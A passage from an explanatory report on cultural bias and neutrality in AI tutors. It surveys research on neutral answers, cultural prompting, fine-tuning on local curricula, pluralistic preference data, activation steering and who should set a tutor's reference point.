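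EduFrameTrap covers only questions that its authors treat as settled. On an open question, a tutor should be willing to change its position. If a student gives a good reason why family duty should come first, the tutor should acknowledge it and perhaps ask about a harder case. A school therefore has to test whether a tutor gives way on settled questions and whether it refuses to change its position on open ones, and it must first decide which questions are open.

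### Four definitions of a neutral answer

Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is impossible. A moderate position is still a position, and saying nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Even a commitment to tolerance puts some values above others. They therefore look for ways to approximate neutrality, and accept that each has drawbacks.

The simplest way to stay neutral is to refuse. A tutor that declines to discuss elders' wishes can't push the student towards either side, and the student will understand that it has declined. But refusing teaches the student nothing and leaves them with whatever view they already had. It can also harm a student who needs to know their rights.

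Giving each side equal space teaches students more, but someone has to choose which sides to include. For example, a discussion of elders' wishes that offers only "obey" and "choose for yourself" leaves out families who expect to decide together. On settled questions, equal space creates false balance.

A tutor could instead try to cover every reasonable view. Fisher and colleagues call this reasonable pluralism, and the OvertonScore measures it. This approach includes minority views, but the answers can become long and hard to follow.

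Stray and colleagues define neutrality by how people respond. For each answer, *s₁* and *s₂* are the shares of the two sides that approve of it. They first discard any answer if another wins more approval from one side and no less from the other. From the remaining answers, they choose the one with the smallest gap between *s₁* and *s₂*. Without the first step, an answer that both sides dislike equally would count as neutral.

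The study tested this definition with 7,434 Americans and 20 questions of value, such as abortion, gun control and taxes on the wealthy. Five models gave their usual answers to 200 prompts taken from Reddit posts. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which had one short paragraph per side and a closing sentence about the trade-offs. Each participant rated one answer on each of four issues without knowing which model had written it. The table gives average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

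| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

On average, the two sides' approval of the balanced answers differed by less than 5%. The gap was equally small for Grok's default answers, but both sides liked them less. Participants' approval of balanced answers was less than 10% lower than their approval of one-sided answers they agreed with, and their fairness ratings were at most 2% lower.

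Some issues were more difficult than the averages suggest. On abortion, a balanced answer lowered conservatives' approval by 26%, and on moving police funding to social services, it lowered liberals' approval by 14%. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to people who objected to seeing the other side at all. Every model's default answers also did worse when the prompt was emotionally or politically charged, as a student's might be after an argument with a parent.

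### Is approval the right aim for teaching?

Approval is worth considering because a state school serves families who disagree with one another, and a tutor that only one side trusts will be hard to keep. Participants who approved of an answer also tended to trust the model and want to use it again. The results suggest that a tutor can discuss most divisive subjects without alienating either side.

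But people also approve of being told they are right. The one-sided answers won the most approval from the side they supported. A student who asks a tutor not to correct them would likewise approve of not being corrected, but good teaching sometimes has to disappoint people.

Approval is also a poor guide to the truth, as Stray and colleagues acknowledge. They expect each side to object to the other's misleading arguments, which should make answers more accurate, but they haven't tested this. They chose questions of value rather than fact. If both sides of a town shared a mistaken belief about vaccines, the most approved answer could well be wrong.

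Their participants were also adults judging an answer they had just read, so the ratings don't show whether anyone learned from it. A more suitable measure for a tutor would be whether students can later explain a view they reject in a way its supporters would accept. This measure still depends on approval, but of the student's understanding rather than the tutor's reply.

In *Productive Discussion Moves in Groups Addressing Controversial Issues*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) recorded 17 groups of three Korean undergraduates discussing dilemmas about household robots. They scored each discussion by how well the group considered and combined different perspectives. Groups scored higher when members acknowledged that a question was ambiguous and when they drew on feelings and experience. The study is small, shows only a correlation and did not involve an AI tutor. It does suggest that, on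 an open question, a tutor could help by admitting that the question is hard and asking what the student has seen at home.

Approval is therefore a useful check on how a tutor handles open questions, but developers shouldn't use it to decide which questions are open. A tutor trained to maximise approval might also give in too easily.

### Who may set the reference point?

Someone has to decide which questions a tutor treats as open and which views it includes. Families, teachers, governments and companies all have some claim to make that decision.

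Parents know their children and live with the results of their education. The European Convention on Human Rights requires states to respect parents' religious and philosophical convictions in teaching. But in a 1976 case about sex education in Denmark, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that schools may teach what some parents oppose if they do so in an objective, critical and pluralistic way. Parents also have a stake in some of the questions students ask. If a student asks whether their elders' wishes should outweigh their own, those elders shouldn't be the only people who decide how the tutor answers.

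Teachers know the subject and their students, so they can tell whether the students all agree and whether a question about marriage is an essay topic or a request for help. But a teacher may be as biased as anyone else, and few have time to check an AI tutor's answers on hundreds of subjects.

A government can claim a democratic mandate. It can set a curriculum in public, and citizens can vote against it or challenge it in court, as happened with Gore's film. But governments also have a strong interest in how schools describe their own history and policies, and an official account can last a long time, as the Soviet campaign to promote Popov shows.

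Companies have the weakest claim to decide what is true or fair, since no student or parent elected them. But they can't avoid setting a default answer, and they know the most about how the model behaves. They should publish the standards they use and let schools change anything they have a right to change.

In July 2025, the White House ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A government may reasonably set conditions for models that citizens of every party pay for, but the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so its definition of neutrality takes a side in an American dispute. The order doesn't cover schools, but Stray and colleagues report that AI companies have responded to it by tuning their models against various tests of neutrality. If a company sells the same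 model abroad, the American definition could influence lessons in other countries.

Many governments and institutions rely on American companies. Singer (2026) reports that Microsoft agreed to provide AI tools and training for over 200,000 students and teachers in the United Arab Emirates. In Kazakhstan, a financial company arranged ChatGPT accounts for 165,000 educators.

El Salvador has one of the most ambitious plans. In December 2025, xAI (2025) announced that it would bring its Grok model to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million students within two years. NDTV reported that the state and the company would develop the tutor together, and that President Nayib Bukele's education reform bans "inclusive language".

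The wider reform has since grown, with help from a US$501 million loan from the World Bank (2026). Estrategia & Negocios (2026) reported in *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* that by October 2026 AI tutoring was expanding to 1,000 schools, with a target of about 500,000 students. The programme had started with ten schools in 2024, before the agreement with xAI, so its results can't simply be credited to Grok. Martínez (2026) reported in *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas* that in August Bukele was still promising "fantastic news" about Grok in schools.

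In September, Bukele said that 171 schools with AI tutors had matched Germany and Sweden on PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds (Minero (2026), in *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*). He later clarified that the scores came from pilot schools and were not the national average (Carranza (2026), in *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa*). Even if the tutors caused the high scores, that wouldn't show whether the tutors treat open questions fairly.

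A harder test would be a student's question about whether Bukele's mass arrests of suspected gang members were just. Many Salvadorans credit the arrests with making their streets safe, while human rights groups have documented the detention of innocent people. The government is a party to that dispute, and xAI is its partner. The tutor's answer would be trustworthy only if people independent of both compiled the facts and the range of views, and if parents and teachers could read the tutor's instructions.

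## Calibrating a tutor through its instructions

A school can't retrain a commercial language model, but it can rewrite the system prompt in an afternoon. Changing these instructions is therefore the first thing to try when an audit finds that a tutor favours one culture. The changes don't always work as intended, so the school has to repeat the audit after each one.

### Measuring, adjusting and measuring again

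The school measures how far the tutor's lessons are from the school's reference point, changes the instructions, and measures again using new lessons. It repeats this until the distance is acceptable.

In the hypothetical audit in Kathmandu, 62% of the tutor's lessons used local examples, compared with 70% in Nepal's textbooks. Suppose the schools decide that a gap of up to 5 points is acceptable. They add an instruction about examples, generate 200 lessons on new topics and find local examples in 74%. The tutor is now 4 points above the textbooks, which is within the accepted gap. The 12-point rise is also larger than the comparison's margin of error of about 9 points.

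The topics have to be new because an instruction may improve only the lessons the schools have already read. Luck can also mislead the schools. If they try ten useless instructions on 20 lessons each, the best of the ten will probably produce local examples in nearly 80% of its lessons. Testing it on new lessons would show that the true rate is still 62%.

The schools also have to recheck the parts of the tutor's behaviour they didn't mean to change. An instruction to use local examples makes the tutor worse if it leads the tutor to set every problem at a momo stall or to make the mathematics easier.

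### Two system prompts for one lesson

A first attempt at instructions for a lesson on compound interest might look like this:

> You are a Nepalese tutor. Teach compound interest to Grade 9 students in Kathmandu. Respect Nepalese culture and avoid Western bias.

The prompt leaves the model to infer what respecting Nepalese culture involves. The model might change only the currency, or it might contradict students less often. "Avoid Western bias" is just as vague, since it doesn't mention summer jobs or any other assumption the tutor should drop.

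A better prompt describes the behaviour the school wants:

> Teach compound interest to Grade 9 students in Kathmandu who have already studied percentages. Use Nepalese rupees. Ask whether the student would like to work with savings in a cooperative, a shopkeeper's loan or plain numbers, and vary the details from problem to problem. Don't assume that the student earns wages, has a bank account or will leave home to study. Set a short practice problem and use the answer to choose the difficulty of the problems that follow. Don't infer ability from the student's name, language, religion or family. Correct mathematical mistakes politely but clearly, even if the student says a teacher or parent gave the answer. If the student asks whether charging interest is wrong, explain the main religious and secular views and who holds them, without choosing between them.

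The first paragraph gives a place and a starting level instead of a nationality, because a tutor can use rupees without playing a Nepalese person. The choice of setting lets students say what is familiar to them, and the rule about varying the details is meant to stop the tutor from repeatedly using the momo stall. The third paragraph keeps the tutor from basing the difficulty of the mathematics on assumptions about a student's background. The rule on mistakes is there because an instruction to be respectful could otherwise lead the tutor to give way when a student is wrong. The last paragraph treats the morality of interest as an open question, but not the arithmetic.

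A tester can check almost every line of this prompt, for example by counting how many lessons mention wages. The prompt is only an illustration, and a school would have to put it through the same cycle as any other prompt. A longer prompt also has more instructions that the model could miss.

### Naming a country

Most research has tested cultural prompting, which is closer to the first prompt. It means telling a model to answer as a person from a named country or culture would, or to answer for such a person. Tao and colleagues asked their ten survey questions again, this time telling the model that it was an average person born and living in a particular country. They did this for 107 countries and territories and measured how far the model's answers were from each population's own.

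Naming the country cut GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought its answers closer for 71% of the countries. GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo improved for 78% and 81%. The averages hide large differences between countries:

| GPT-4o's distance from | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
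| Andorra | 0.21 | 2.26 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |

The four European countries in the table had little to gain, because GPT-4o's default answers already resembled those of people there. A Finnish school that added the instruction without measuring first would have turned a close match into a poor one. The match for Taiwan got worse even though it was already poor, so a large initial distance doesn't guarantee an improvement.

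Luther and Brown tested the same remedy on eight models with the Hofstede survey, using system prompts for six countries. Across all the models, the distance from the named country fell by 22% for India, 19% for Japan, 17% for China and 13% for the United States. It rose by 4% for Iran and 14% for France. Every model they prompted for France gave answers closer to those of Americans than to those of the French. This may be because much English text about France comes from outsiders, but the study didn't test that. Llama 3.1 moved away from the named country in five of the six cases.

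A role can also change how a model weighs the group against the individual. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) studied OpenAI's GPT and ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, asking the models in English to "assume the role of a Chinese person" shifted their answers noticeably towards Chinese patterns. The article doesn't give the size of the shift, and the researchers treat the result as exploratory.

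All these results concern survey answers, which don't reliably predict how a tutor will behave in lessons. Matching local opinion is also a poor aim when a student asks about human origins or elders' wishes. A tutor's instructions should therefore describe the student's surroundings without asking the tutor to adopt local opinions.

### Letting software search for the wording

Small changes in wording can matter, so Eren, Cook and colleagues automated the cycle of writing and testing instructions in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026). One model proposed instructions, and the model under test used each of them to answer Tao's ten questions for a set of countries. The software calculated the average distance between these answers and the real survey answers, kept the instructions that did best and used them to guide further proposals. The researchers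 ran the search five times, each time holding back a different fifth of the countries and measuring the final instruction on those.

The table compares the most successful version of the search with a simple opening, "You are a citizen of" the named country.

| Average distance | No country named | Simple opening | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
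| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The search beat the simple opening for four of the five models but did worse for Llama 3.3. Its success also depended on which model proposed the instructions. When a very small model proposed them, Gemma 3 did worse than it had with the simple opening. Results for some countries got worse even where the average improved.

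A school could give the software a more relevant target than survey answers, such as the share of lessons with local examples. But this kind of search improves only what the school measures.

### Changing the language of the prompt

A school in Cairo might expect instructions in Arabic to make its tutor more Egyptian. Lu, Song and Zhang's main finding gives this some support, because the models gave more group-minded answers in Chinese than in English. When the researchers asked GPT to choose an insurance slogan, it favoured "Your future, your peace of mind" in English and leaned towards one about "your family's future" in Chinese.

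In *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) looked for the same effect in eight newer models, using 30 to 60 questions in each of four experiments. The overall effect of language was negligible, though a few models changed their answers on particular tasks. The original questions weren't public, so Sun and Wang wrote their own. They also required the models to give reasons. In one experiment they told the models to respond as an average Chinese person in both languages, which could have hidden an effect of language. Their results are good evidence that the effect is fragile, but they don't show that the original finding was wrong.

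*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025), a second study by the pair who tested the six countries, compares the two remedies directly. Luther and Brown surveyed four OpenAI models and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, each in English and Chinese. The table shows the six models' total distance from each country's survey scores. In the lower two rows, the prompt names the country in the column heading.

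| Prompt | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| English, no country | 1,350 | 655 |
| Chinese, no country | 1,145 | 868 |
| English, country named | 948 | 682 |
| Chinese, country named | 1,059 | 855 |

Switching to Chinese reduced the distance between the models' answers and China's by 15%, while an English instruction naming China reduced it by 30%. Doing both worked less well than the English instruction alone. Even at their closest, the models' answers were further from China's than their ordinary English answers were from those of the United States. No combination of language and instruction brought GPT-5 or either DeepSeek model close to China's answers.

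The language of the instructions also doesn't identify a student's country, since Arabic instructions could be for a student in Morocco or Iraq. Changing the language may also only replace one cultural default with another. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* tested models on everyday questions about food, festivals and manners, and found that ordinary answers in Chinese leaned towards East Asia 38% to 48% of the time and towards the West 8% to 14%.

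The more serious problem is lower-quality teaching. *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) tested six models in English and six other languages. The models had to identify a student's misconception, choose suitable feedback, tutor a simulated student and grade translations. Excluding translation grading, the average score was 70.9% in English, 67.4% in Arabic, 63.1% in Hindi and 49.7% in Telugu, a language with about 96 million speakers.

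In the tutoring task, a weaker model played a student who had made a mistake, and the tutor had to lead the student to the right answer without revealing it. GPT-4o gave the answer away in 2.5% of the English conversations and 40.5% of the Telugu ones. Some of that gap may come from the simulated student, whose Telugu was probably poor, and machine translation may have made the exercises harder to follow.

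The researchers also varied the language of the instructions while keeping the exercises in the student's language. Models scored 71.6% on average with English instructions and 66.2% with translated ones, but the difference depended heavily on the model. On misconceptions in Ukrainian exercises, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 93% with English instructions and 57% with Ukrainian ones, while GPT-4o scored 96% with both. Newer models may handle translated instructions better, but a school should start with English instructions, tell the tutor to reply in the student's language, and switch only if translated instructions do better in its own tests.

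### Combining several cultural roles

A single role gives one perspective, so some researchers use several roles and merge the answers. In the multi-agent debate, one model plays five characters: an urban planner in Amsterdam, a student from Guangzhou, a health worker in Nairobi, a caterer in Amman and an engineer in Chennai. Each character answers the question, reads the other four answers and revises its own to find common ground. A final step merges the five revisions into one reply, so each question takes 11 calls to the model.

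The researchers tested this on 100 questions in English, with GPT-4o playing every role. Eight judge models labelled each answer as culturally neutral or as leaning towards a region. On average, they labelled 47.6% of GPT-4o's ordinary answers neutral and 57.6% of the debated ones. In a separate test, several judges with different cultural roles voted on each answer, and the neutral share rose from 69% to 86%. Ties counted as neutral, which may have raised both figures.

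The eight judges behind this average disagreed widely, so the size of the improvement depends largely on which judge is used. The share of answers that GPT-4o rated neutral rose from 60% to 94%, though GPT-4o had also written the answers. The share barely changed for three other judges, and it fell from 30% to 21% for DeepSeek-R1. The judges also disagreed about the ordinary answers, with one rating 99% of them neutral and another only 10%.

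With one judge, the neutral share rose from 53% after one round of debate to 80% after two, then fell to 64% after three. The researchers suspect that too many revisions remove useful detail.

A search for common ground is particularly risky in teaching because it could remove the disagreement that a student needs to understand. On whether a child should obey their elders, for example, it could produce only a mild statement about respect. The debate is also designed to produce answers that favour no region, so a question about festive food gets dishes from several continents, which may not help a student in Kathmandu who needs one familiar example.

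*Toward Inclusive Educational AI* (Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar system for education. It draws on multiplexity, a framework with roots in Islamic thought in which reason, intuition and revelation count as sources of knowledge alongside empirical science. In the simpler version, the system prompt explains these principles. In the fuller version, a coordinator divides the question among characters with different cultural perspectives, and a final "multiplex" character combines their contributions.

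They tried both on 47 questions, from mathematics and laboratory work to ethics and history. GPT-4o picked out the cultural references in each answer and sorted them into eight groups, such as Western, Islamic and African. If *pᵢ* is the share of references that belong to group *i*, the evenness score is:

evenness = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ* ÷ log 8

The score is 100% if every group has an equal share of the references and 0% if one group has them all. If two groups had half each, the score would be 33%. Four models averaged 3.25% with no special instructions, the score that would result if about 99% of the references were to one culture. The multiplex system prompt raised the average to 19%. The version with several characters, tested only with GPT-4o, reached 98%.

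The instructions require each character to write its own part of the answer, so a score near 100% is unsurprising. Equal shares are also a strange goal for most lessons. A history of algebra should probably give more space to scholars in Baghdad than to Latin America, and an explanation of a laboratory method may need no cultural references at all. The framework is not neutral either, since many teachers would object to a science lesson that treated revelation as a source of evidence.

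Mushtaq and colleagues also report that the version with several characters showed no negative sentiment towards any culture. GPT-4o, which had written the answers, again judged them. Negative remarks were already rare, so there was little to remove. The researchers also consider a neutral tone a shortcoming because it may reflect a lack of appreciation.

By that measure, a warm description of chhaupadi as a cherished tradition would score better than an accurate account of the women who died from it. A lesson on the Atlantic slave trade would score best if it included something pleasant about the traders' culture. A tutor that judges every society by the same standard will sometimes have to be negative.

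### What teachers put in their instructions

Teachers don't seem to write about culture unprompted. In *Will It Teach as Intended?*, Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 27 American middle-school teachers about an hour to build and test a classroom chatbot. The teachers described its purpose in one box and its rules in another. Two analysts sorted what the teachers wrote into categories, starting from an existing list and adding new ones where necessary.

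| What the rules covered | Teachers |
|---|---|
| Teaching strategy, such as working step by step | 24 |
| Course material | 21 |
| The learning task | 19 |
| Limits, such as not giving direct answers | 14 |
| Adapting to the learner | 13 |
| Character and tone | 2 |
| Format of the answers | 2 |
| Lesson planning | 0 |

None of the eight categories concerns culture or viewpoint. Adapting to the learner meant matching the student's age, vocabulary or prior knowledge. A stray remark about culture could have been counted under another category, and the activities were in science and computing, where viewpoint matters less than in history. Still, the result suggests that a form with blank boxes won't lead many teachers to think about cultural bias. More of them might do so if the form included a question such as "Where do your students live, and what should the tutor not assume about them?"

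Writing a rule also doesn't ensure that the chatbot follows it. The researchers assessed the 27 chatbots with a judge model that they had checked against their own ratings. It rated 19 as adequately following their rules and 16 as adequately serving their stated purpose. One teacher told a chatbot not to give the answer and found that whether it followed the instruction depended on the underlying model. A school that changes the model behind its tutor therefore needs to retest its instructions.

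### Instructions that fade, exaggerate or flatten

A tutor may follow its instructions at first and drift back to its defaults as the conversation gets longer. Riahi and colleagues describe such drift as a frequent problem but didn't measure it. The studies of cultural prompting don't show whether it happens, because they used short survey questions instead of long conversations. A school could test for it by asking for the same lesson at the start of many conversations and again after 30 messages in each. If local examples appear in 74% of the early lessons and 60% of the late ones, the instruction is losing its effect. The tutor's software could then repeat the main rules just before each reply. Jakesch and colleagues used this method to keep their writing assistant biased.

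Instructions can also make a model adjust its answers too much. In their study of six countries, Luther and Brown found that GPT-4.1's scores on each survey dimension varied by an average of 76 points depending on the country in the prompt, and GPT-5's by 73, compared with 34 for Mistral Large. They conclude that the two OpenAI models adjusted too much, since neither was among the three best matches overall.

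A wide range is a sign of exaggeration only if the real populations differ less. A more direct measure divides the gap between a model's answers for two countries by the gap between real people's answers. Suppose Indians average 2.5 and Americans 3.5 on a scale that runs from putting family first to putting the individual first. If a tutor's answers average 1.5 for India and 4.0 for the United States, its gap is 2.5 points where the real one is 1, so it exaggerates the difference by a factor of 2.5.

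A tutor could match both averages and still treat everyone in a country as alike, so a test also has to compare the spread of answers, as Rystrøm and colleagues did. The closest measurement for lessons comes from Suchdev and Lovato, who found that maths problems lost variety when they were adapted. A school can count the names, festivals and family arrangements in its own tutor's lessons in the same way. If every family in 200 lessons celebrates Dashain, Nepal's largest Hindu festival, the instructions have led the tutor to leave out the country's Muslims, Christians and many of its Buddhists.

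## Calibrating through training or the choice of model

A system prompt can only bring out what a model has already learned. If the model has learned little about Korean local government, prompting it to teach the subject will produce vague or mistaken lessons. Developers can instead change the model itself by training it on local texts, training it on the preferences of people from several countries, or altering its internal calculations as it generates text. Few schools can do any of this, but a ministry or company may do it for them, and a school can often choose a different model.

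### Further training on local texts and curricula

Training on local material can take two forms. Continued pretraining resumes the model's original task of predicting the next token, now on a collection of local texts. Fine-tuning trains the model on example answers and takes less computing. Both change the numbers inside the model, so they can affect its answers on any subject.

*NileChat* (2025) describes a small model for speakers of Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Its developers continued pretraining Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B on millions of educational articles, which another model had translated from English into the two dialects. Translation teaches a model the dialect but can keep the original's cultural assumptions. For example, an American article about a teenager's summer job is still about a summer job after it is translated into Moroccan Arabic. The developers therefore also had a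 model write new texts using local characters, expressions and news.

New training can also make a model lose earlier abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The usual precaution is to mix in some of the original training text. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, reports a 50% replay of the original text during continued pretraining, followed by fine-tuning on subjects such as Arabic poetry and dream interpretation.

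For the experiment closest to schooling, reported in *From National Curricula to Cultural Awareness*, Yoo, Cho and colleagues (2026) took 357 learning goals from South Korea's social studies curriculum and kept the 158 that involved specifically Korean knowledge. Language models turned each goal into 18 questions, counting rewordings and translations, and one of the researchers checked and corrected the questions before translation. Four open models then answered every question at three levels of difficulty, producing 34,128 question-and-answer pairs.

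The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on these pairs and, for comparison, on other material. The first three tests in the table measure knowledge of Korean culture, and KorNAT measures agreement with Korean social values and common knowledge.

| Fine-tuning material | CLIcK | BLEnD | CulturalBench | KorNAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.587 | 0.842 | 0.585 | 0.679 |
| General questions in Korean | 0.615 | 0.853 | 0.611 | 0.682 |
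| Curriculum text | 0.633 | 0.866 | 0.615 | 0.721 |
| Questions made without the curriculum | 0.636 | 0.870 | 0.624 | 0.736 |
| Questions made from the curriculum | 0.662 | 0.891 | 0.634 | 0.744 |

Questions made from the curriculum helped most. But questions made by the same method without the curriculum produced more than half of the gain on every test, and nearly 90% of the gain on KorNAT. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from practice in answering questions about Korea. All four tests concern Korea, so they don't show whether the model got worse at anything else, and none of them tests the model in a lesson.

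Yoo and colleagues warn that a model trained on a curriculum can also learn the curriculum's biases. On diplomatic questions, they advise developers not to add geopolitical claims beyond the curriculum's framing. South Korea and Japan, for example, both claim a group of islets that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima. A tutor trained on either country's curriculum would probably teach that the islets belong to that country. It would match its reference point but present an unresolved dispute as settled.

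Another reason to retest controversial subjects after fine-tuning is that fine-tuned models tend to be less consistent on them, according to research cited in *Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?* (2025).

### Preferences from several countries

Raters in Brazil or India could correct a Western default through preference training, but only if at least one of the candidate answers they compare is the kind they want. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. If every candidate answer is that healing takes time, a rater who would have preferred a reply about faith cannot express that preference.

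In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, to choose between answers to everyday requests that were written to express different values. They then had 21 models answer the same requests. In English, the models' answers were almost all secular and self-expressive, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. Even within the United States, people's preferences varied far more than the models' answers did.

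The usual way to get four candidate answers is to ask a model the same question four times. On average, only 15% of these sets included an answer that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that put security first. Asking instead for four answers at once "that represent diverse values" raised the figures to 60% and 53%, so the models could write such answers but rarely did so by default.

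Training worked much better when the candidate answers were varied. For each of four values, GPT-4o picked the candidate that expressed it better, and the researchers trained two Llama models on those choices. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's answers with the original's. The trained models won about half the time with ordinary candidates, as they would by chance, and about 70% to 90% of the time with varied ones. The experiment shows that models can learn a value from varied candidates, but not that people would prefer the trained models, because GPT-4o both made the choices and graded the results.

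The researchers built the Community Alignment dataset to record people's own choices. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see where raters disagreed.

That disagreement can disappear in training. If 60 of 100 raters prefer a secular reply to the grieving user and 40 prefer a religious one, training on the pooled choices will tend to make the secular reply more likely for everyone. Training a separate version for each country leaves the same problem within each country, because each has minorities too. The dataset also includes no African or Arab country.

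### Shifting the model's internal activations

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations of some layers while the model runs, without permanently changing the model.

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, found the numbers to add by using dilemmas with two possible choices. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with days off that employees choose themselves. The researchers ran the model on each dilemma twice, once with the secular choice and once with the traditional one, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. The average difference over many dilemmas is the steering vector *v*. If *h* is a layer's normal activations, the steered ones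 are:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength. A positive value pushes the model towards secular choices and a negative one towards traditional choices. Increasing α above about 0.5 or 0.6 had no further effect.

The researchers tested three small open models, using survey results from Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam as targets. On average, combining steering with a prompt that named the country brought the models' choices closer to the targets than either method did alone. But the researchers couldn't shift one kind of value without shifting another. For every unit that steering alone moved a model along the intended axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map, the model also moved 0.72 to 0.81 units along the other axis. A school that wanted its tutor to give more weight to economic security could end up with one that also gives more weight to religion. The two axes also correlate among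 real countries (0.47), so the models may have learned the link from people.

Steering can also lower accuracy. On 1,000 general test questions, Gemma's score fell from 60.8% to 56.4% with steering alone and to 53.0% with one of the combined methods. A detailed country prompt without steering lowered it to 56.2%, so cultural prompting can reduce accuracy as much as steering alone. The other two models lost at most about 3 points.

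In *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), steering improved average scores on cultural knowledge by less than half a percentage point, and steering some layers made the results worse.

*YaPO* (Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues, 2026) aims to make steering more precise. A second network translates the activations into a much longer list of features, few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, so changing it has fewer side effects. The method then uses pairs of better and worse answers to learn which features to change.

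The researchers tested it on questions about everyday habits in 15 cultural settings. On questions that named the country, the share of correct answers from a small Gemma model rose from 33.5% to 53.2% for Portugal, but only from 43.1% to 47.7% for Egypt and from 12.6% to 14.0% for Morocco. The model's general knowledge did not measurably decline. Google's Gemini generated the answers that counted as correct and the researchers filtered them, so the scores may partly measure agreement with Gemini's description of Moroccan life.

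### Matching a population's answers

A developer who changes a model needs a target, and one candidate is the spread of opinion in a population. Suppose a survey asks whether an eldest child should turn down a job abroad to care for ageing parents. A model answers the same question many times, with these results:

| View | Population (%) | Model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The child's own choice comes first | 50 | 80 |
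| The parents' needs come first | 30 | 15 |
| The family should decide together | 20 | 5 |

To match the population, 30% of the model's answers would have to move from the first view to the other two, 15% to each. In general, the share that has to move is half the sum of the differences, here (30 + 15 + 15) ÷ 2 = 30.

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) describes how to train a model towards such a target. Each training example consists of a question, a description of a group and the share of the group that chose each option. The model computes a probability for each option, and training reduces the distance between the two sets of shares. If *pᵢ* is the population's share for option *i* and *qᵢ* is the model's, the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

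Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ* ÷ *qᵢ*)

The divergence for the invented survey is about 0.25. If the model's shares were 80%, 19.5% and 0.5%, it would still have to change 30% of its answers, but the divergence would be about 0.63, because the formula heavily penalises a model that almost never expresses a view many people hold.

*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) found that fine-tuning a small Llama model raised one measure of similarity to real survey answers by 34.3%. The fine-tuned models did fairly well on new countries but worse on new questions. This is a drawback for a tutor because students ask things that no survey has covered.

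A model that matches the population can still give every student a one-sided lesson. If 100 students ask about the eldest child, about 50 will get a case for personal choice, 30 for the parents' needs and 20 for deciding together. Adding up the answers in an audit would show a match with the population, even though each student had read only one view.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls this kind of match distributional pluralism and distinguishes it from Overton pluralism, which the OvertonScore measures. For an open question, a student needs Overton pluralism, meaning a single reply that covers the whole range of reasonable views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train one model, even a small one, to give such replies without the separate community models and summariser that an earlier system needed.

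Matching a tutor's answers to a population's opinions is even worse on settled questions. If a fifth of a country believes that global warming is natural, a perfectly matched tutor would teach that to a fifth of its students. Matching would be more useful for creating fictional speakers in a class debate, where the point is to show how opinion is divided.

### Would a locally built model be better?

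If a model's cultural values came mainly from the country where it was built, a school could choose a local model. Some studies support this premise. In a four-page workshop paper, *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, Kan, He and colleagues (2026) found that Western models put individualist values such as autonomy first, while Chinese models favoured relational values such as harmony. They attribute the difference to both pretraining and human feedback, and call for locally aligned models.

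Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about ChatGPT and Baidu's ErnieBot in *AI models as cultural beings*, published in PNAS Nexus. They gave multiple-choice questions based on psychological scales to two versions of each model. Each model's answers largely reflected the norms, values and ways of thinking of its home culture.

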